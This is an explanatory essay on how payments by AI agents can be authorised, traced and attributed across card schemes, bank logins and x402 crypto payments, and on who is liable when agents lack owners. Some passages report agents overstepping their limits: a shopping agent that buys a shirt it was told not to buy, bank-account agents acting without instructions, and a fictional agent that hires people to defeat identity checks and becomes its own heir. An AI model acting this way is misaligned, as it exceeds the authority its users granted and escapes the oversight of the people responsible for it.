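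EMVCo's draft concentrates on permissions that last for more than one purchase. If a user gives an agent $100 a week for groceries and it spends $60 through each of two wallets, it has overspent, but each wallet's records show spending within the limit. EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", a shared system in which participants could register a consumer's permission and look it up before, during and after a payment. This could also solve the problem of finding the records later, but it would create a central store of what people have asked their agents to buy.

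### Three questions after a disputed purchase

In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that once an agent can move money, others need to know who authorised an action, what limits applied and how to reconstruct it afterward. The card schemes produce evidence on each point, but even an accurate record may not be enough.

| Question | Evidence | Why it may not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
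| Which agent paid? | The agent's signature, checked against a network's registry | The signature may identify a product with millions of users |
| Who authorised it? | A signature on the limits | A thief may have had the user's phone, or the agent's provider may have signed |
| Did the purchase match the instruction? | The limits, compared with the signed basket | The limits may misstate what the user asked for |

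*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop can show an order from the user's account, the payment service can show the charge, and the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy. Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, points out that all three records may be accurate, yet nothing connects the charge to the task.

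This can happen because the user gave the agent standing permission to use the shop account, perhaps weeks earlier. Many sites grant such access through OAuth, which issues the agent's software a token so that it does not need the user's password. The token still works on the day of the search, so the shop accepts it and completes the sale. The shop does not receive the user's instruction "do not buy", which stays with the agent's provider.

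Luitel suggests turning each instruction into a signed rule that the shop would check before completing an order. In this case, the rule would allow a 15-minute search but no purchase. Every company would record a random reference number for the task, and the provider would also keep the user's original words. A shop that required an AP2 mandate would have refused the shirt order, because the user had signed nothing that allowed a purchase. But the same agent could have bought the shirt from a shop that still accepted the ordinary token.

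A mandate also records only the agent's version of the request. If the user asks for a shirt suitable for a funeral and the agent writes "one shirt, under $30", an orange shirt satisfies the mandate. The user sees and approves the limits, which gives some protection, but people routinely approve screens they have barely read. AP2 does not specify how the agent should derive the limits from the request, so the user's original words may be kept only in the provider's log of the conversation.

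Congress and the US standards agency, NIST, have begun to look at such evidence. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies. NIST's February 2026 draft on agents' identity and permissions initially covers agents inside organisations and leaves consumers' agents for later. AP2 also does not determine who pays for the shirt.

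### Agents that log in as the customer

A customer who gives an agent their bank username and password grants a cruder form of standing permission. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that large American banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts. The customers had generally agreed to this, though it broke most banks' rules. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. One executive said the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had broken in.

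Mills relied mostly on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", which does not rule out agents that customers had given access. Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi have restricted them.

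If $4,000 leaves an account at 3 a.m., the customer may have sent it, the customer's agent may have followed or misread an instruction, or a thief may have used a stolen password. The bank's login record shows the customer's name in every case. A network address in a data centre might suggest that a program logged in, but not whose program it was. The bill for a stolen API key presents a similar problem, but a bank customer may have shared the login deliberately. Under US rules on electronic transfers, a bank generally need not refund a transfer by someone to whom the customer gave the login, unless the customer had told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

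Banks' fraud controls assume that a human is behind every session, according to Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that 52 percent of banks in a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud-prevention software, could not tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40 percent across all industries.

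The card schemes do little about this, because a bank transfer involves neither a shop nor a card. A separate login for the agent would help more. Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken read-only access to accounts, and Mills reports that most banks allow this for agents or are moving toward it. The stockbroker Robinhood goes further by offering accounts for agents with separate funds, spending limits and a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Robinhood leaves the risk with the customer. Either arrangement would let the institution distinguish the agent's acts from the customer's in its logs, so a court would not have to guess who had ordered a transfer.

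### Agents that never enrol

A card thief has no reason to register an agent, because the thief's program can open an ordinary browser, type in a stolen card number and imitate a person, as Methbot did with fake mouse movements. A shop that wants human customers has to accept orders from ordinary browsers.

Enrolment can still make thieves easier to find among the visitors that have not enrolled. Suppose a shop detects 1,000 automated visitors a day, of which 950 are legitimate shopping agents and 50 are run by thieves. Blocking them all would turn away 19 legitimate agents for each one run by a thief. If 90 percent of the legitimate agents enrol and the thieves' agents do not, 145 unidentified visitors remain, and thieves run about a third of them. Blocking that group, or asking it for extra proof, is much easier to justify. The benefit shrinks as more of the thieves' agents pass as human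 shoppers.

The fake phone shop would avoid the schemes differently, because its agent sells. A buyer's enrolled, well-behaved agent could order a phone from it, and every signature would be valid. The buyer would at least have a signed promise to deliver a particular phone at a particular price, which should make a refund easier to get. An investigator would still need the acquiring bank's file to identify the seller. The shop's agent might also buy a web address or advertising. If it used an enrolled shopping agent, the purchase could lead to a cardholder, but the operator could avoid this by filling in the card form without enrolling.

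MJ Rathbun's attack involved no purchase. Even if the operator had registered the agent for shopping, signatures on its purchases would not have connected it to an article about Scott Shambaugh. The signing method could be more useful here than the payment schemes. Mastercard's framework uses Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard for identifying automated visitors to websites, and Visa has aligned its protocol with it. A site such as GitHub could require the same kind of signature before letting agents post. It could then match the signing key against a registry, but only for operators who admitted they were running an agent.

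### Deciding which agents may shop

The schemes plausibly reduce some kinds of fraud. A token that works for only one basket is little use to a thief, and a $200 limit holds even if an attacker fully controls the agent. How much fraud the schemes prevent in practice is unknown, and the figure would be hard to interpret if criminals moved to shops that do not take part.

The registries also give Visa and Mastercard a say in which agents can trade. If many shops admit only approved agents, a developer whom both networks reject loses most of the market without a court hearing, much as a pharmacy without an acquiring bank did. The networks have a financial incentive to reject some agents, because they earn money when people pay by card and a good shopping agent might look for a cheaper way to pay, such as a bank transfer or a stablecoin. No evidence has emerged that either network has rejected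 an agent for that reason.

Certification probably suits large companies best. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer has no compliance department, can rewrite the agent's instructions daily, and may find that no certificate covers the changed agent. A shared KYA framework could spare small developers a second set of tests. It could also mean that a developer refused by one network is refused by all of them, which is a good reason for the networks to keep their decisions separate. GLEIF warns more generally against trust frameworks that lock users into one platform.

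AP2's outside credential could give much of the protection with less gatekeeping. AP2 notes that a user with such a credential can delegate to many different agents without the shop needing a relationship with each agent's provider. The shop would check that someone whose identity a bank had verified approved the purchase, and would care less about which software made it. Knowing who approved the purchase is also closer to what a court needs, since a court can order a person or a company to pay damages but not a program. Bad software could still annoy shops or mislead its own users, so the networks would have some reason to test agents and suspend those that misbehave. Developers should then be able to see the criteria, learn why an agent failed and appeal to someone outside the network.

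## Agents that pay from crypto wallets

The card networks' schemes rely on a bank to have checked the customer's identity, but an agent that pays in crypto doesn't need a bank. Gong points out that in conventional finance, software cannot become a counterparty until somebody has opened an account and passed identity checks. A program can control a crypto address without either step.

A crypto wallet is a program or device that holds a secret key. The key signs transfers from the wallet's address, which works somewhat like an account number, and anyone with a copy of the key can spend the money. An exchange that keeps keys for its customers usually knows who those customers are. The owner of a private wallet keeps the key themselves. An agent may hold a key directly or have permission to sign with one. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun,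 as an example of a system that allows this.

Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. The most important one here is USDC, whose issuer, Circle, promises to redeem each coin for a dollar.

### Buying a price list for one cent

Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, introduced the x402 protocol in May 2025 to let programs pay for web services one request at a time. Suppose the phone shop's agent wants a list of current resale prices from a service that charges one cent. Coinbase's *How it works* describes the steps in such a payment.

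1. The agent asks the service for the list.
2. The service answers with code 402, "Payment Required", an old and little-used part of the web's basic language. The answer includes the price, the address to pay and the coins the service accepts.
3. The agent's software signs a permission to move one cent of USDC out of its wallet, and repeats the request with the permission attached.
4. The service asks a facilitator, a company that handles x402 payments, to check the permission.
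5. The service prepares the list and asks the facilitator to settle the payment.
6. The facilitator submits the permission to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and pays the network's fee.
7. The service sends the agent the list.

Payments settle in about a second. According to Coinbase's *FAQ*, nobody can reverse them, so a seller has to send a new payment to refund the buyer.

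An agent that pays from a crypto wallet may never open an account with the seller. Cloudflare's *x402* presents this as a convenience, since clients pay "without accounts, sessions, or API keys". The lack of an account would hinder an investigator, because a model provider or server company that sold its services this way might have no billing record except a wallet address. Anyone can see the payment on the ledger, but the ledger omits most of what a victim would want to know.

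| Question | On the public ledger | Who may know more |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The wallet's address | Whoever funded the wallet, or the exchange they used |
| Who received the money? | The seller's address | The facilitator, if the seller has an account there |
| How much, and when? | The exact amount and time | |
| What did the money buy? | Nothing | The web service, if it keeps logs |
| Did an agent, a simple script or a person sign? | Nothing | The companies that ran the model and the server |

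The ledger doesn't show that the payment used x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the web messages are exchanged off the ledger, which records only an ordinary authorised transfer of USDC. The paper therefore treats its count of such transfers as an upper limit on x402 payments.

### How much of the trade is real

By the third quarter of 2026, programs had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) takes these figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company. More than 87 percent of the payments were for less than ten cents, too little to cover a card company's fees.

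Most x402 payments on Base probably had nothing to do with trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million of them, made between September 2025 and June 2026 and worth $44.1 million in all. It traced the money into and out of the wallets to see whether it reached anyone else.

| What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
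| A wallet paid itself, or the money went round a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Payer and recipient belong to one group of linked wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| The recipient is outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments, almost entirely to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds of each other in November 2025. Such payments are cheap to fake because facilitators cover the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the whole count for about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

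Genuine trade was therefore between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue from outside that service's group of linked wallets. The upper figure is the amount the researchers could not show to be fictitious. The range is wide because linked wallets may belong to a company that serves real customers, and an unlisted recipient may be a real business.

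Agents' share of the trade is smaller still. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. About half remained after he removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. He judged that 0.6 to 7.5 percent of that half came from agents, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of what Michael Smith made from fake listeners. Hodge's test assumes that agents vary their purchases, so it would miss an agent that bought the same data every day.

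### Truth Terminal's money

Truth Terminal is the best-known agent with a fortune of its own. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on a free model from Meta and gave it limited autonomy to post on X, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In 2024 it asked for money in its posts, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. Ayrey told the BBC that Andreessen first checked privately that the agent was truly autonomous, but Andreessen did not comment (BBC, *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, 2025).

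In October 2024 an anonymous account replied to one of the agent's posts with a link to a new joke coin called GOAT. The agent promoted it, the price rose sharply, and holders sent coins to both Ayrey and the agent. dev.ua puts the wallet's peak value at about $50 million. People who sold GOAT near the top presumably profited too, at the expense of those who bought from them.

Ayrey controlled the wallet. In a statement reproduced by IQ.wiki, he wrote that it "is managed by me" and that he would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. When Andreessen's bitcoin arrived, the Daily Dot could not tell whether the agent had any access to it, but saw that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. Those transfers are public, but they don't show what the money bought, if anything. The agent had asked for part of the grant to go to Ayrey,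 its creator, as a stipend, so some of the money may have paid him.

Anyone harmed by Truth Terminal would have known whom to sue, but only because Ayrey publicised his role. If he had stayed anonymous, the same ledger entries would have led only to wallet addresses.

Smaller agents often have a more visible backer. An artist's post on CUNY Academic Commons (2026) says the artist manually sent the USDC for an agent's purchase in March 2026 from a Coinbase account. The public receipt does not include the artist's name, but Coinbase could identify them. Agents with their own wallets also need repeated deposits. Grigera Naón reports that about 90 percent of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, and each deposit gives an investigator another chance to find the person behind it.

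### From an address to a person

*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), by Meiklejohn and colleagues, showed how to connect addresses that look separate. Several of the researchers had also traced the spam pharmacies' banks, and they again began by buying things. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, and noted which addresses each service used.

They then grouped addresses by who controlled them. Suppose somebody has three bitcoins at one address and four at another, and pays a shop six. The payment draws on both addresses and needs both keys, so one person or company probably controls them. The remaining bitcoin usually goes to a new address belonging to the payer, which joins the group as well. Once the researchers had identified one address in a group, they could label the rest, and they named more than 1.8 million addresses this way. The names were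 mostly those of services, so to learn which customer was behind a payment, an investigator had to follow the coins to an exchange and demand its records.

An x402 payment comes from a single address, so investigators have to look at who funded that address. Ling and colleagues found one funder that had given 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a service advertised as lnpay, which returned 98 percent of the money to the funder. This pattern strongly suggests a common controller. A shared funder alone is weaker evidence, because a company that manages wallets for thousands of customers may fund them all from one account.

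The researchers could not name the people behind the three wallets that paid themselves, but they found that the wallets' first money came from the exchanges Binance and Gate. If those exchanges checked their customers' identities properly, a court order might be enough to identify the people behind the wallets.

The prosecution of Roman Sterlingov shows how long such a lead can last. From 2011 to 2021 he ran Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoins to hide where they came from. American investigators traced his 2011 payment for its web address. He had bought bitcoins with euros on the exchange Mt. Gox, moved them through several Bitcoin addresses, and traded them for another digital currency, which he used to pay. The Mt. Gox records included his home address and telephone number. A jury convicted him in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him that November to twelve and a half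 years in prison.

Sterlingov said he had only been a customer of Bitcoin Fog. His lawyers attacked the tracing software as unscientific because nobody had published its error rate. The judge let the jury hear the evidence, which was reasonable given that emails and account records supported it. A case that rested on the software's grouping alone would be much weaker.

### Where the trail fades

A mixer takes in coins from many people and pays out the same amounts to new addresses. If 100 people each put in one bitcoin, any one withdrawal could belong to any of them. Timing and later spending may narrow the list of suspects, but a one-in-100 chance that someone made the withdrawal would not justify an arrest.

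An investigator can trace coins to an exchange that ignores identity rules, but the exchange's customer file may contain a false name or be empty. The exchange may also be in a country that will not enforce a foreign court's order.

Agents could make a third gap more common, because the money they earn may never reach an exchange. An operator who wants to live on the income usually has to cash out, but an agent that earns stablecoins can spend them directly on model access and servers. Even then, someone usually sent the agent its first coins, and the public ledger keeps a record of that payment indefinitely, long after a hosting company has deleted its logs.

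### Who has to identify stablecoin users

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, is the first American law written for stablecoins and takes effect by 18 January 2027. It treats issuers as financial institutions under anti-money-laundering laws, and requires them to verify their account holders' identities and to be able to freeze coins on a lawful order.

The issuer of a widely used coin deals directly with few of its holders, because most buy it on an exchange. In April 2026, FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed rules that separate the issuer's own sales and redemptions from later transfers between other people. The issuer would generally not have to report suspicious activity in those later transfers, but it would need to be able to block them.

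| Party | Does it have to establish who the user is? |
|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Yes, for customers who deal with it directly |
| American exchange | Yes, for its account holders, under older rules |
| x402 facilitator | The Act does not mention facilitators, and their duties probably depend on whether they control the money |
| Owner of a private wallet | No |

CryptoSlate reports that hosted facilitators do screen payments against sanctions lists. Screening can block payments involving a known bad address, but it does not reveal who owns an unknown one.

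Extending identity checks to private wallets would close an obvious gap, but it would reduce users' privacy more than a bank's checks do. Crypto payments, unlike bank payments, are usually recorded publicly, so if a list connecting names to wallets leaked, anyone could look up every payment those people had made from them.

The power to freeze coins may matter more to victims than the identity checks. According to Hodge, 99.6 percent of the value moved through x402 was in USDC, which Circle issues, so an agent that relies on x402 depends on Circle even more than the spam pharmacies depended on a bank in Baku. In August 2022 Circle froze about $75,000 at addresses that the Treasury had just sanctioned. A freeze, like closing a bank account, works even if nobody knows the operator's name. But it can also hurt an innocent owner, and an operator who expects a freeze can switch to a coin that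 has no issuer.

### Software with no obvious owner

Two American cases tested what happens when people say that nobody owns their software. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, unlicensed software let people make leveraged bets on crypto prices. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote on changes using tokens. They told members that this would protect the project from regulators.

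The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such bets, sued the DAO itself in September 2022. It served the papers through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in the DAO's online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this but told the agency to also serve at least one identifiable token holder if it could. It served Bean and Kistner. He held that the agency could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, like a club. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

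A default judgment is weak authority because no opponent tested the argument. The case also depended on members who could vote, and an agent that nobody controls has no members to serve with court papers.

*Van Loon v. Treasury* had the opposite outcome. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer that North Korean hackers used, and six of its users sued. Tornado Cash runs partly on Ethereum blockchain programs that its developers had permanently given up the power to change. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the sanctions law covers property, and that these programs were not property because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

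An agent with a wallet is easier for a court to reach than those programs were. It usually runs on a company's server, calls a model that someone hosts, and holds coins that are plainly property. American prosecutors can already sue coins directly, as they did in *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*. To collect the coins, they still need the wallet's key or the help of an issuer that can freeze them.

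### When the operator is dead or gone

Most agents would soon stop without their operators, because the card on the model provider's account would expire and the server bill would go unpaid. An agent that earns enough crypto to cover these bills could keep running after its operator dies, loses the key or dissolves the company that ran it.

Hu and Fangting (2026) write in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent on a blockchain cannot die but "can only go bankrupt", and that anyone who tops up its wallet revives it. They cite Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successors. The agents run in sealed hardware that can keep a key secret even from the person who started them. If such an agent began to defraud people, even a perfect trace of its payments could lead to a dead person or to nobody.

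For centuries, shipping law has let courts arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did, whether or not the owner turns up. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating ownerless agents similarly, so that a court could seize an agent's money or stop its software. Victims would receive only as much as the wallet held. Agents are also cheaper and easier to hide than ships, and they can be copied.

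*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) proposes giving untraceable agents new owners. An untraceable agent running on a large cloud company's servers would belong to the first party to gain access and take custody of it, and the government or a charity could pay a bounty for capturing agents that nobody wanted. The new owner would have to pay taxes and could be held responsible for later harm. This would not help people the agent had already harmed. It could also reward thieves, since it is hard for outsiders to tell an abandoned agent from one whose owner is temporarily away.

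Other proposals would link a person to the agent before anything goes wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that ties each AI system to at least one identified person or company and provides a way to revoke the system's authority to act. The companies that Arbel and colleagues propose would also help with inheritance, because shares in a company pass to the owner's heirs. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), these companies are useful because they would keep all of one user's agents together.

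In a work of fiction written with the help of language models, Hu and Fangting imagined a rule of this kind, a technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then looked for ways to defeat it. Their attackers bribed officials to declare living owners dead, and in the last round an agent hired people to pass identity checks on its behalf and became its own heir. Model resellers already get borrowed identities from a market, which makes that ending more plausible than it sounds. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

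A deposit would still be there to pay victims even if the person named in a register had died. American oil companies post bonds so that the authorities can plug their wells if the companies disappear, but the bonds have been far too small. In 2019 Congress's auditors found that they averaged about $2,100 for each well on federal land, while cleaning up a well could cost $20,000 or much more. An agent's deposit would have the same problem. If the phone shop took $300 from each of 40 buyers, a $500 deposit would repay about four cents of every dollar they lost. A deposit large enough to cover all their losses would put off many honest hobbyists.

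Insurance spreads that cost, so each operator can pay a small premium for much larger cover. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for some autonomous robots, with a fund for harm that no policy covered. Insurers could also help to find orphans by requiring a living person to renew each policy every year. An agent would then lose its cover within a year of its operator's death, and websites or facilitators could refuse to deal with it. But insurers commonly exclude deliberate crimes, so the buyers of the imaginary phones would probably have to rely on such a fund.

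In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, using a levy on insurers that insured motorists ultimately pay. A similar fund for agents could pay victims without waiting for anyone to find the operator. It would need some proof that an agent had caused the loss, and a way to stop people from using agents to take money from their own accounts and then claiming compensation.
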